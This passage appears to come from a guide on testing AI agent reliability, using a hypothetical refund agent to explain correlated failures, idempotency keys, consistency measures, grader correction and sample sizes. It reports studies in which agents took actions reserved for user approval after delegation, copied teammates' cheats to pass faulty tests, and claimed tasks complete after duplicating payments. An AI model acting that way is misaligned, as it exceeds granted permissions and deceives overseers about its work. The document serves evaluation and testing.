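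Errors also cluster. An agent that misreads the order will probably then apply the wrong policy clause and pay the wrong amount. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes one form of this, called self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make errors after making some earlier in the task. It estimates from a manual reading of failed runs that 20–48% of failures on three agent benchmarks resembled this pattern, but notes that judging individual steps is subjective.

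When failures cluster in the same sessions, the success rate can be higher than the product rule suggests. If each of ten steps fails in 0.7% of sessions and the agent never recovers, the success rate could be anywhere from 93.0%, if no two failures fall in the same session, to 99.3%, if the same sessions fail at every step. The shop can't tell from the step failure rates alone where its agent lies in that range.

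### Agents that share a model

Correlated errors are more dangerous when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the agents' reliabilities in this case, and cite an experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026). The main part of the experiment used 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another, with each agent's success or failure judged by fixed rules. In 6,000 missions, both agents ran on the same small model, mistral-small-24b. The first agent failed 39.4% of the time and the second 37.2%.

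| Result with the same model | Expected if failures were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents fail | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Both agents succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |

When at least one agent failed, both failed 90% of the time. Some of this overlap may have arisen because the second agent received bad work from the first, but the same pattern appeared in smaller experiments where the agents never saw each other's output. Using a model from another company for one of the agents weakened the association, but when at least one agent failed, both still failed 79% of the time.

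Suppose the refund shop adds a second agent to check every refund. In a test on wrong refunds that staff made up, the checker misses one in ten. If it missed the same share in live use, 40 of the day's 400 wrong refunds would get past it. But if it runs on the same model as the first agent and misreads the same policy clauses, it might miss six in ten, or 240 a day. The shop should therefore test the checker on mistakes that the first agent has actually made.

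### Long chains of delegation

The second experiment that Pan and colleagues cite, *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), concerns instructions that get lost as agents pass work along. The researchers wrote 600 office tasks in which some actions had to wait for the user's approval. For example, an agent had to prepare a batch of supplier payments without issuing them, although it had the tool to issue them.

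Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks. In hierarchies, where supervisors divide the work and pass it down, the rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. The deeper hierarchies also had a task completion rate 4.6 percentage points higher, so a tester who measured only completion would have preferred them.

More than seven in ten losses of the restriction happened at the first handoff, however deep the hierarchy. Deeper hierarchies did not consistently lose the restriction more often, but they gave agents more opportunities to act without it. They also involved more handoffs and tool calls, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of depth.

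Testing each model separately would not have predicted how a mixed team behaved. Agents took reserved actions in an average of 1.0% of tasks in hierarchies made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, and 9.4% in those made up entirely of the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano. The rate was 24.9% when Sol led and Nano carried out the work. Sol often left out the restriction on these actions when it delegated, but rarely took them when it did the work itself. Nano did what the shortened instructions seemed to allow.

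The refund shop would run the same risk if its agent passed payments to a second agent. "Refund £240 on this order" is a complete instruction, but it leaves out the rule that staff must approve anything over £200. In the experiment, a separate check of every tool call against the user's original request reduced unauthorised actions for every combination of models and lowered completion by only 1.6 points overall.

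### A session that fails although every part works

Suppose the shop owes a customer £15 of store credit for a late delivery. The agent asks the credit service to add it. The service is busy, so after 30 seconds the tool reports a timeout. The agent looks at the customer's account, finds no credit and sends a second request, which succeeds. A minute later the service processes the first request and adds another £15.

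Every part worked as intended. The service carried out each valid request once, the tool correctly reported that no reply had come, and the account page was accurate when the agent read it. The agent also checked before retrying, as a careful engineer would advise. The shop could still pay customers twice even if every part passed thorough tests.

When an agent retries a call after a timeout, the retry completes the task if the first call failed, but creates a duplicate if that call is still running or has finished unseen (*RetryBench*, 2026). *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents create such duplicates in 25,930 simulated sessions with nine recent models. The strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of sessions when a lookup could reveal what had happened, but in 56% when the first request was still on its way. In 90% of all sessions with a duplicate,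 the agent reported that it had completed the task.

A better model would not remove this fault. Li proves that an agent that only checks and retries cannot guarantee both completion and the absence of duplicates unless it knows the longest time a request can take. The remedy is for the tool to accept a unique label, called an idempotency key, with the request. If the agent reuses the key when it retries, the service can recognise the repeat and ignore it. When every tool that changed something accepted a key, the share of sessions with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

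*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers, calls the general problem a "decomposition mismatch". Conventional testing judges the whole system from tests of its parts and of a limited set of interactions between them, but agents often fail through interactions outside that set. The shop therefore also needs tests that run whole sessions and then inspect the customer's account. Huo and colleagues point out that such tests are hard to build because they need a nearly complete copy of the live system, realistic customers and a way to check every side effect. For the tests to find the double credit, the copy would also have to include a slow credit service.

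### Agents that see one another's work

Two studies from November 2026 compared how the same model behaves alone and alongside other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running the model gpt-5.6-luna. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code to fit the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete.

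Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file, which listed teammates' code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

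Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see an accepted cheat, and in all 84 of those cases it reported the faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the rest, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

Vaid argues that agents treated acceptance as permission to cheat. A single sentence in the instructions, saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. A teammate's cheat also shows an agent how to pass the test, which may explain why many agents copied even cheats that had been rejected.

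A tester who ran these agents one at a time and gave them only the task would have recorded 7% and missed most of the problem. Vaid recommends that tests let agents see other agents' graded work. All the tasks were programming problems with a planted flaw, so the percentages do not apply to refunds, but the shop could have a similar weakness. Suppose its agents share a file of closed cases, and an automatic check closes any case that has a reason code. If one agent enters "damaged" to get a late return through the check, others may copy it. A test that starts with an empty file would not reveal the copying.

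*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. They couldn't do both, so the experiment measured which goal they gave up. The researchers ran each model about 30 times as a single agent and about 30 times as a team.

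With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points. A single-agent test would not have predicted either result, and a team test on one task would have poorly predicted the result on the other.

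The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer looked after its own module, and teams were less likely to test the assembled program or to repair the harm they found. Statistically adjusting for these behaviours removed 84% of the gap. The explanation fitted the recommender task less well. Mutual review and a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a named safety lead who could change any part of the program. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

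If the shop split its refund agent into one agent that finds the order, one that reads the policy and one that pays, the third might pay without checking that the second had dealt with the restocking fee. The shop could use the original agent's results as a target, but it would have to test the three new agents together against that target.

### What the refund agent depends on

Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, describe an agent in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When someone asked how the staff would find out if it stopped working correctly, nobody could answer. Levy and Berger recommend starting with a map of everything the agent needs. For the refund agent, the map might look like this:

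| Dependency | A change that could alter behaviour | Who or what can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version under the same name | Provider |
| Model settings | A higher temperature | Shop or provider |
| Provider's servers | New GPUs or software, heavier load, a router that uses a cheaper model more often | Provider, other customers |
| Prompt | A new sentence about when a case counts as closed | Shop |
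| Control logic | A lower limit on steps, a shorter timeout | Shop |
| Tools | A renamed field, a reworded description, a slower credit service | Shop, outside suppliers |
| Permissions | An expired password, a higher refund limit | Shop |
| Order data | Missing dispatch records | Shop, couriers |
| Policy text and its search index | A shorter returns period, an index that still holds the old one | Shop |
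| Memory | An outdated note about a customer | The agent itself, shop |
| Checks whose results the agent sees | A looser rule for closing a case | Shop |
| Other agents | A second agent that makes payments, or a new model inside it | Shop |
| Customers | A rush of returns after Christmas, a phrase that spreads online because it gets fees waived | Customers |
| Staff | Slower approval of large refunds | Shop |
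| Date and scheduled jobs | A return deadline that passes mid-session, a nightly update that fails | The calendar, shop |

Changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. The double-credit case combined a 30-second timeout with a slow credit service, and either a fast service or a timeout of several minutes would have prevented the problem.

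## Defining acceptable behaviour so that it can be tested

If the shop asks for a "predictable" agent, nobody can test whether it has one, because the word doesn't set a requirement that an agent can meet or miss. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim has meaning only if it comes with a definition of failure, documented evidence and an operating envelope, which is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim should hold. Since no such agent is free of failures, the shop also has to decide how often it will tolerate each kind of failure.

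### A requirement for the refund agent

A definition of failure should cover how the agent acts as well as the result. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. No harm follows because the caller is the account holder, but anyone who guessed a reference could use the same gap. Pan and colleagues likewise count unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and policy violations as failures. They count it as a success when a system finds that it cannot support a conclusion and passes the case to a person. The shop needs to limit how many cases the agent can pass to staff, because an agent that passed on every case would never be counted as failing.

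With invented tolerances, the shop's definition might look like this:

| Class | What counts as a failure | Tolerated share of sessions | Sessions a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Paying the wrong person, revealing another customer's details, acting without an identity check, paying over £200 without staff approval | 1 in 100,000 | One every five days |
| Serious | Any other payment of the wrong amount, including a duplicate | 3% | 600 |
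| Moderate | Refusing a refund that was due, promising one without paying it, passing staff a case the agent should have handled | 6% | 1,200 |

A real shop would start with the cost of errors. If a wrong refund costs £15 on average to put right, 600 wrong refunds a day cost £9,000, which the shop can compare with the wages and error rate of human staff. The limits should also depend on whether anyone checks the agent's work, and the refund agent acts alone on refunds of up to £200. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its output but unacceptable if it acts alone.

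Each session counts once, under its most serious failure, so that a string of small errors cannot outweigh a data leak. The classes are also measured separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a high average score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also keeps its measures separate, and tells testers to set the minimum acceptable results before the runs. A shop that sets its limits afterwards can choose limits its agent has already met.

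The operating envelope for the same requirement might be:

- **Users:** customers with a UK account who write in English.
- **Inputs:** text messages about a single order worth less than £200. Mistakes and haggling are inside the envelope, but organised fraud is outside it and needs its own tests.
- **Tools:** the current order database, policy search and payment tool, each replying within 30 seconds.
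- **Configuration:** named versions of the model, prompt, control logic and refund policy.
- **Load:** up to 30,000 sessions a day.

The agent will still receive cases outside the envelope. The shop requires the agent to pass these to staff, and testers can check that it does.

No envelope of this kind will be complete. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, and engineers calculate it from a known pattern of demands. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent has no fixed pattern of demands, since people can write anything to it. The shop can describe the conditions as "text messages about a single order", but it cannot list every message people might send.

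### Measuring consistency

The tolerated rates are averages over sessions, so the shop also needs outcome consistency, the measure from Rabanser and colleagues introduced in the first section. It is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate on one task.

The formula comes from the variance of the results. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at 0.25, when *p* is 0.5. Dividing by 0.25 puts the variance on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)².

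The paper's preprint used an incorrect formula for consistency. According to the researchers' website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the old formula overstated the spread of pass/fail results, so every task with mixed results scored 0. Under the corrected formula, a task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36. Consistency scores from the preprint are therefore not comparable with those in the final version.

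When there are few runs, even the corrected score tends to be higher than its long-run value. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 50%, five runs will lean one way or the other by chance, and the score will average 0.2 instead of 0. At a true rate of 93%, it will average 0.79 instead of 0.74. This is not a mistake, because the researchers chose to describe the runs they observed rather than estimate a long-run value, but a shop should compare only scores from the same number of runs.

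Two other common measures cover several runs of the same task. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If the runs are independent, these are 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and *p*^*k*. The table compares the two versions of the refund agent from the first section. The "even" agent succeeds 93% of the time on every task, and the "split" agent always fails on the same 7% of tasks.

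| Measure | Even agent | Split agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 93% | 93% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| Pass@5 | over 99.99% | 93% |
| Pass^5 | 70% | 93% |

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that a tester has to calculate pass^*k* for each task and then average the results. Raising the overall 93% to the fifth power would give 70% for both agents, which is 23 points too low for the split agent.

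They also warn that the simple estimate for a single task tends to be too high. If an agent succeeds in 16 of 20 runs, the simple estimate of pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The unbiased estimate is 28%, which is the share of all possible sets of five runs from the 20 in which all five succeeded.

Pass@*k* suits work in which somebody can recognise a success and discard the failures, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Pass^*k* is closer to what the shop needs, because the shop cannot discard a payment, and five customers with the same case should all get the right refund. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund request in three runs out of five and denies it in the other two, which could bring complaints and even legal claims.

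### Which agent is easier to manage

The split agent is easier to manage if the shop can recognise its failing cases, about 1,400 a day, in time to send them to staff. Engineers can also reproduce each failure whenever they want to study it.

If the failing cases have no visible feature in common, the shop loses this advantage. The split agent also fails the same people every time, so a customer whose way of writing triggers a failure will get the wrong result however often they try. Its success rate depends on the mix of requests, so if the kinds it fails on grow from 7% of requests to 20% after Christmas, the rate drops to 80%, while the even agent's stays at 93%.

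The shop could instead have the even agent work out each refund three times before paying and use the majority answer. If the errors were independent, this would raise success from 93% to 98.6%, at about three times the cost. Real errors are probably not independent, because the same model may misread the same clause each time. Voting would not change the split agent's results.

An agent can score high on consistency and still perform badly. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports that this old model succeeded in only 20.5% of runs on an airline customer-service test, but had an outcome consistency of 0.76 because it failed so consistently. The shop therefore needs to set a minimum success rate alongside any consistency target.

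Current models differ from one another much as the two invented agents do. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Sorting the tasks into the groups that *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses, which are consistently solved, inconsistently solved and never solved, separates two models with nearly equal averages:

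| Model | Average success | Solved in all 20 runs | Solved in some runs | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 tasks | 129 tasks | 147 tasks |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 tasks | 408 tasks | 31 tasks |

GPT-6 Astra resembles the split agent. A company could give it the kinds of task it always solves and keep the others for staff. Kimi-K3 can solve almost any of the tasks at least once, but a company could leave few of them to it. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts do not prove that a task is safe to leave to an agent.

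### Reliability across 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues applied outcome consistency and eleven other measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. They set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it.

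| Dimension | What the measures cover | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether runs of one task end alike, take similar actions in a similar order, and use similar resources | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | How much of its success rate an agent keeps when conditions change | Five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations; faults in 20% of tool calls; renamed data fields and new date formats |
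| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | GPT-4o checks each trace against a list of rules |

Reliability improved much less than accuracy (see the first section). Overall reliability, the average of the first three dimensions, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

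Outcome consistency was modest for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. For refunds, a varying order is mostly harmless as long as the identity check comes before the payment.

Most models coped well with faults and changed data formats, but the result for faults is weaker than it looks. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, so only about 2% of calls would end in an error that the agent had to deal with. Models differed more in how well they handled reworded tasks, especially on GAIA. On τ-bench, where an agent can take only a few kinds of action, most of the leading models lost little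 accuracy.

The newer models, particularly Anthropic's, gave confidence ratings closer to their actual success rates, but such ratings don't necessarily show which answers are wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet its ratings are the same for failures and successes. On τ-bench, picking out the high-confidence runs worked no better than picking at random for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The refund shop should therefore not use its agent's stated confidence to decide which cases go to staff unless its own tests show that this works.

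Newer models also broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is also the violation that matters most to the shop.

The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks cover few of the tasks that agents do, and that they tried only one control program on each. With 26 airline tasks, each task is worth almost four percentage points. A temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in live use, and the GPT-4o judge also makes mistakes. The choice of measures and how to combine them is also partly subjective. Varied output is a fault in a refund agent but useful in a brainstorming tool.

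One objection to the whole approach, discussed by Rabanser and colleagues, is that separate measures of reliability will be redundant if models become capable enough, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. The researchers accept this for perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it and that two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can differ in ways that matter to their users. Later results from Li and colleagues support this reply. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 5, averaged only 66.5%, and GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had almost the same average with very different patterns of failure.

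The objection will become stronger for outcome consistency as agents improve. The score cannot fall below 0.74 at an average success rate of 93%, or below 0.96 at 99%, so it will add less and less information. The objection is weaker for robustness and safety. An agent that succeeds in 99% of tests may still fail when customers word their requests differently, and the 1% of tests it fails may include data leaks.

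### Grading without a single right answer

Before any of these rates can be calculated, a rule, a person or a model has to grade each run as acceptable or not. Software testers call the difficulty of making this decision the oracle problem. Huo and colleagues consider it especially acute for agents, because many responses to the same request can be equally acceptable.

**Rules on the final state.** A refund payment must be the same on every run, even if the wording of the message varies. A grader can therefore ignore the conversation and compare the shop's final records with the correct ones. Li and colleagues grade almost all their tasks this way. A run passes only if it makes every required change and no others.

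They also checked what weaker graders would have missed. Of 79,853 failed runs, 85% ended with a normal closing message. A grader that checked only for such a message, at least one changed record, and no error in the last tool reply would have passed 67% of the failures. In 43% of them, the agent had made a change that the task did not call for.

Someone must write down the correct final state for each task, so this method suits prepared tests better than live sessions. The answer key can also be wrong, as it was for the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues excluded those tasks, the agents scored higher on accuracy and appeared better calibrated. If the key marks a correct answer as wrong, an agent that was rightly confident in that answer looks overconfident.

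**Properties that must always hold.** Some rules apply to every session, whatever the right refund is:

- The refund never exceeds what the customer paid.
- The identity check comes before any payment.
- The agent pays for each returned item at most once.
- The amount in the final message equals the amount paid.

Software can check these rules on every trace, including traces of live sessions. Huo and colleagues report that developers rarely turn what they notice in traces into automatic checks, partly because the tools that record traces are separate from the tools that run tests. Property checks suit the critical class well, but they miss many ordinary errors. For example, if the agent pays £36 when £40 was due, it still satisfies all four rules.

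**Relations between paired inputs.** A tester may not know the right answer to either of two requests but still know how the answers should be related. Software engineers call checking such relations metamorphic testing. For example, "You sent the wrong colour" and "this isn't the colour I ordered" should lead to the same refund for the same jacket. If one wording leads to a refund of £36 and the other £40, at least one refund is wrong. Similarly, the refund for two identical jackets should be twice the refund for one, and changing the customer's name should make no difference.

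Because the agent is non-deterministic, its results for two wordings of the same request can differ by chance. If it handles each wording correctly 93% of the time, about 13% of pairs will contain one success and one failure. The tester therefore has to repeat both requests and compare their success rates. Matching answers are also weak evidence of correct behaviour, since both may be wrong.

**Human review.** It is hard to write rules that check whether a refusal was clear or polite. People can judge this, though they need written criteria and some practice. In one part of a study by Li and colleagues, two reviewers labelled 40 example messages, discussed their disagreements and helped to settle the criteria. They then labelled 120 new messages separately, without seeing any automatic labels, and agreed on 114. The main drawback of human review is the time it takes. At three minutes a session,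 reviewing all of the refund agent's 20,000 daily sessions would take 1,000 hours, so the shop can review only a sample.

**Model graders.** A language model can read every trace and compare it with written criteria at a fraction of that cost, but it makes mistakes. To audit the simulated customers in the tests, Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to find messages in which a customer had invented or contradicted an important fact, and to debate any disagreements. The models flagged 1,227 of 19,390 messages. The 120 messages that the reviewers checked included 60 flagged and 60 unflagged ones. One reviewer confirmed 32 of the flagged messages and the other confirmed 30. Both agreed with the models on all the unflagged messages.

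About half of the flags were therefore false alarms, although the sample suggests that the models labelled about 97% of all messages correctly. When failures are rare, a small error rate on the many good cases produces as many flags as the real failures do. The audit also shows that a simulated customer can make a test invalid. If the customer invents an order number, the agent may fail the test even if it behaves correctly.

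### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The shop can calculate a refund by rule once it knows why the customer is returning the item, but customers give the reason in their own words. Suppose the shop therefore uses a model grader to look for wrong refund amounts, and the grader flags 5% of sessions. That rate seems to exceed the 3% limit for serious failures.

To interpret the figure, the shop needs to know two things about the grader. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable sessions that it passes. The shop can estimate both by having staff grade a sample of sessions without seeing the grader's verdicts. Suppose the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity 97%. If *r* is the true failure rate, the flagged share is made up of real failures caught and good sessions wrongly flagged:

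flagged share = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87

which is about 2.3%, within the limit. In a day of 20,000 sessions, the numbers would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 414 | 46 | 460 |
| Right amount | 586 | 18,954 | 19,540 |
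| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

Nearly six in ten flags are false alarms, and 46 wrong payments go unnoticed. The correction improves the shop's estimate of the overall rate but does not show which flagged sessions are real failures, so staff still have to check them.

The estimate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. If specificity were 98% instead of 97%, the estimated true failure rate would be 3.4%, and the agent would miss its target. Sensitivity matters less here, since lowering it from 90% to 80% would raise the estimate only to 2.6%. If the shop measured specificity on 200 acceptable sessions and the grader wrongly flagged six, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 6.4%. That would put the agent's failure rate between zero and about 4%. The shop would need to grade many more sessions by hand before it could say whether the agent had met its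 target (see "Deciding how many runs a test needs").

Grader errors distort measures of consistency even more than they distort averages. If an agent handles a task correctly every time, a grader with 97% specificity will pass all five of five runs only 86% of the time, and all 20 of 20 runs only 54% of the time, so a perfectly consistent agent will look inconsistent. To measure pass^*k*, the shop should use rules that check the final state wherever it can, or have a person check each failure that breaks a streak of successes.

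The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same. They may change when the shop replaces the agent's model, because the new model may make mistakes that the grader seldom catches. A grader that runs on the same model as the agent is a particular risk, as with the checking agent in the previous section. Staff should therefore grade a fresh sample by hand after any change to the agent or the grader. The sample should include sessions that the grader passed, because checking only the flagged ones won't show how many failures it misses.

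## Deciding how many runs a test needs

Suppose the refund agent has been handling 93% of sessions correctly, and the shop fears that a model update has cut this to 83%. A tester runs one session, and the agent handles it correctly. This is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because an unchanged agent is only 1.12 times as likely to pass as a worsened one. A failure would be stronger evidence of a decline, because a worsened agent is 2.4 times as likely to fail, but an unchanged agent also fails about once in 14 sessions.

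### Confidence intervals and three verdicts

A confidence interval is a range of success rates that fit the results. The method behind a 95% interval gives a range that contains the true rate in 95% of tests. The width of the range depends on the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For *n* independent runs with a measured success rate *p*, it is

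SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the standard error beside every score. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. If the agent passes 93 of 100 runs, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points and the interval runs from 88% to 98%.

This formula fails when nearly every run passes. After 20 passes in 20 runs it gives a standard error of zero, as if no doubt remained. Bhardwaj therefore uses the Wilson interval in AgentAssay, his testing framework:

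(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

After 20 passes in 20 runs, this gives 84% to 100%.

AgentAssay compares the interval with a threshold and returns one of three verdicts. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the test is inconclusive. With a threshold of 90%, the refund agent might get these verdicts:

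| Runs | Passes | 95% Wilson interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21% to 100% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 93 | 86% to 97% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | Fail |
| 400 | 372 | 90.1% to 95.1% | Pass |

If a result is inconclusive, the shop should run more tests or, if it can't afford them, decide under uncertainty. When testing a new prompt, for example, it might keep the old one until it has better evidence.

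The shop can use the same arithmetic to work out how many sessions staff must grade by hand before it can rely on the model grader from the previous section. That grader wrongly flagged 3% of good sessions. To show that wrong refunds were below its 3% limit, the shop would need to know that rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. Staff would have to grade about 2,800 good sessions, which would take 140 hours at three minutes each, even if the shop knew the other quantities exactly.

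### False alarms, power and the number of runs

To choose the number of runs in advance, the shop has to set three values. The first is the smallest fall in the success rate that it wants to detect, here from 93% to 83%. The second is the false-alarm rate, the probability that the test reports a fall when there has been none, which the shop sets at 5%. The third is the power, the probability that the test detects a fall of the chosen size, which the shop sets at 90%. The test is one-sided, meaning that it checks only for a fall.

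If the shop compares the agent with a fixed baseline *p*₀, and *p*₁ is the worsened rate, the number of runs is

*n* = [(*z*α√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*β√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

Here *z*α is 1.645 and *z*β is 1.282, because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard errors above its centre and 10% lies more than 1.282 above it. The alarm limit has to sit 1.645 standard errors below 93% and 1.282 standard errors above 83%, and *n* is the number of runs at which both distances fit into the ten-point gap:

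*n* = [(1.645 × 0.255 + 1.282 × 0.376) / 0.10]² ≈ 81.2, or 82 runs

If the shop instead tests the old and new versions side by side, both measured rates are uncertain. Bhardwaj gives the formula for this case:

*n* = (*z*α + *z*β)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)² = 8.56 × 0.2062 / 0.01 ≈ 177 runs of each version

The comparison therefore takes 354 runs in all, more than four times the 82 needed to test against a fixed baseline. The smaller test is sound if 93% is a requirement, or if the shop measured it over many thousands of sessions. If the 93% came from 100 old test runs, the true baseline might have been 86%, and the smaller test would not have the intended error rates.

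Smaller falls need far more runs:

| Fall to detect | Runs against a fixed baseline | Runs per version when comparing two |
|---|---|---|
| 93% to 83% | 82 | 177 |
| 93% to 88% | 280 | 585 |
| 93% to 90% | 719 | 1,476 |
| 93% to 92% | about 5,900 | about 11,900 |

Both formulas are approximations and are slightly off when failures are few. With 82 runs, an alarm at ten or more failures has an exact false-alarm rate of 6.0%. Raising the threshold to 11 lowers that rate to 2.8%, but it also lowers the power to 84%. With 89 runs and an alarm at 11 or more failures, the false-alarm rate is 4.6% and the power is 91%, so the test meets both targets. None of these tests suits critical failures, which the shop tolerates once in 100,000 sessions (see "What a test suite cannot cover").

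The shop can compare two versions using fewer tasks if it gives both versions the same ones and analyses the difference on each. Miller calls the reduction in variance "free", because it needs no extra runs. In the best case, the new version fails every task that the old one failed and ten more in every hundred. The variance of the differences is then 0.09 instead of 0.2062, and 78 tasks are enough instead of 177. The method helps only if the two versions tend to fail the same tasks. It would not help with the "even" agent from the previous section, which fails equally often on every task.

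As an example, Miller calculates how many questions are needed to detect a three-point difference between two models, with a two-sided false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%. He gets 969 and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. However, he uses the wrong variance for the differences. The correlation he assumes gives a variance of 1/12, not 1/9, so 727 questions would be enough.

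### More tasks or more repeats

All these figures assume independent runs, but repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about other tasks. Suppose the shop writes 20 refund tasks and runs each 50 times. With 1,000 results and a success rate of 93%, the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.8 points. But if each task always passes or always fails, the last 49 runs of each task add no information. The shop then has only 20 independent observations, and the standard error is √(0.0651/20), or 5.7 points.

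Most agents lie between these extremes. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, split the variance of a score into two parts. With *N* tasks and *R* runs of each, it is

Variance = (*B* + *W*/*R*) / *N*

*B* is the variance in the true success rate between tasks. *W* is the variance within tasks, the average of *p*(1 − *p*). More repeats of each task reduce only *W*'s contribution to the variance of the measured success rate, while more tasks reduce the contributions of both. For a given average success rate, the sum of *B* and *W* is fixed. At 93% it is 0.0651. This is all *W* for the even agent and all *B* for the "split" agent, which always fails on the same tasks.

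The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks, *B*/(*B* + *W*). Treating all runs as independent understates the variance of the average score by a factor of 1 + (*R* − 1)*ρ*, called the design effect. The researchers gave 16 models 99 programming problems, ran each problem five times with each of two prompts, and found a median *ρ* of 0.74. If the refund agent had the same *ρ*, the design effect for 50 runs per task would be 37. The 1,000 results would give as much precision as about 27 independent ones, with a standard error of 4.9 points.

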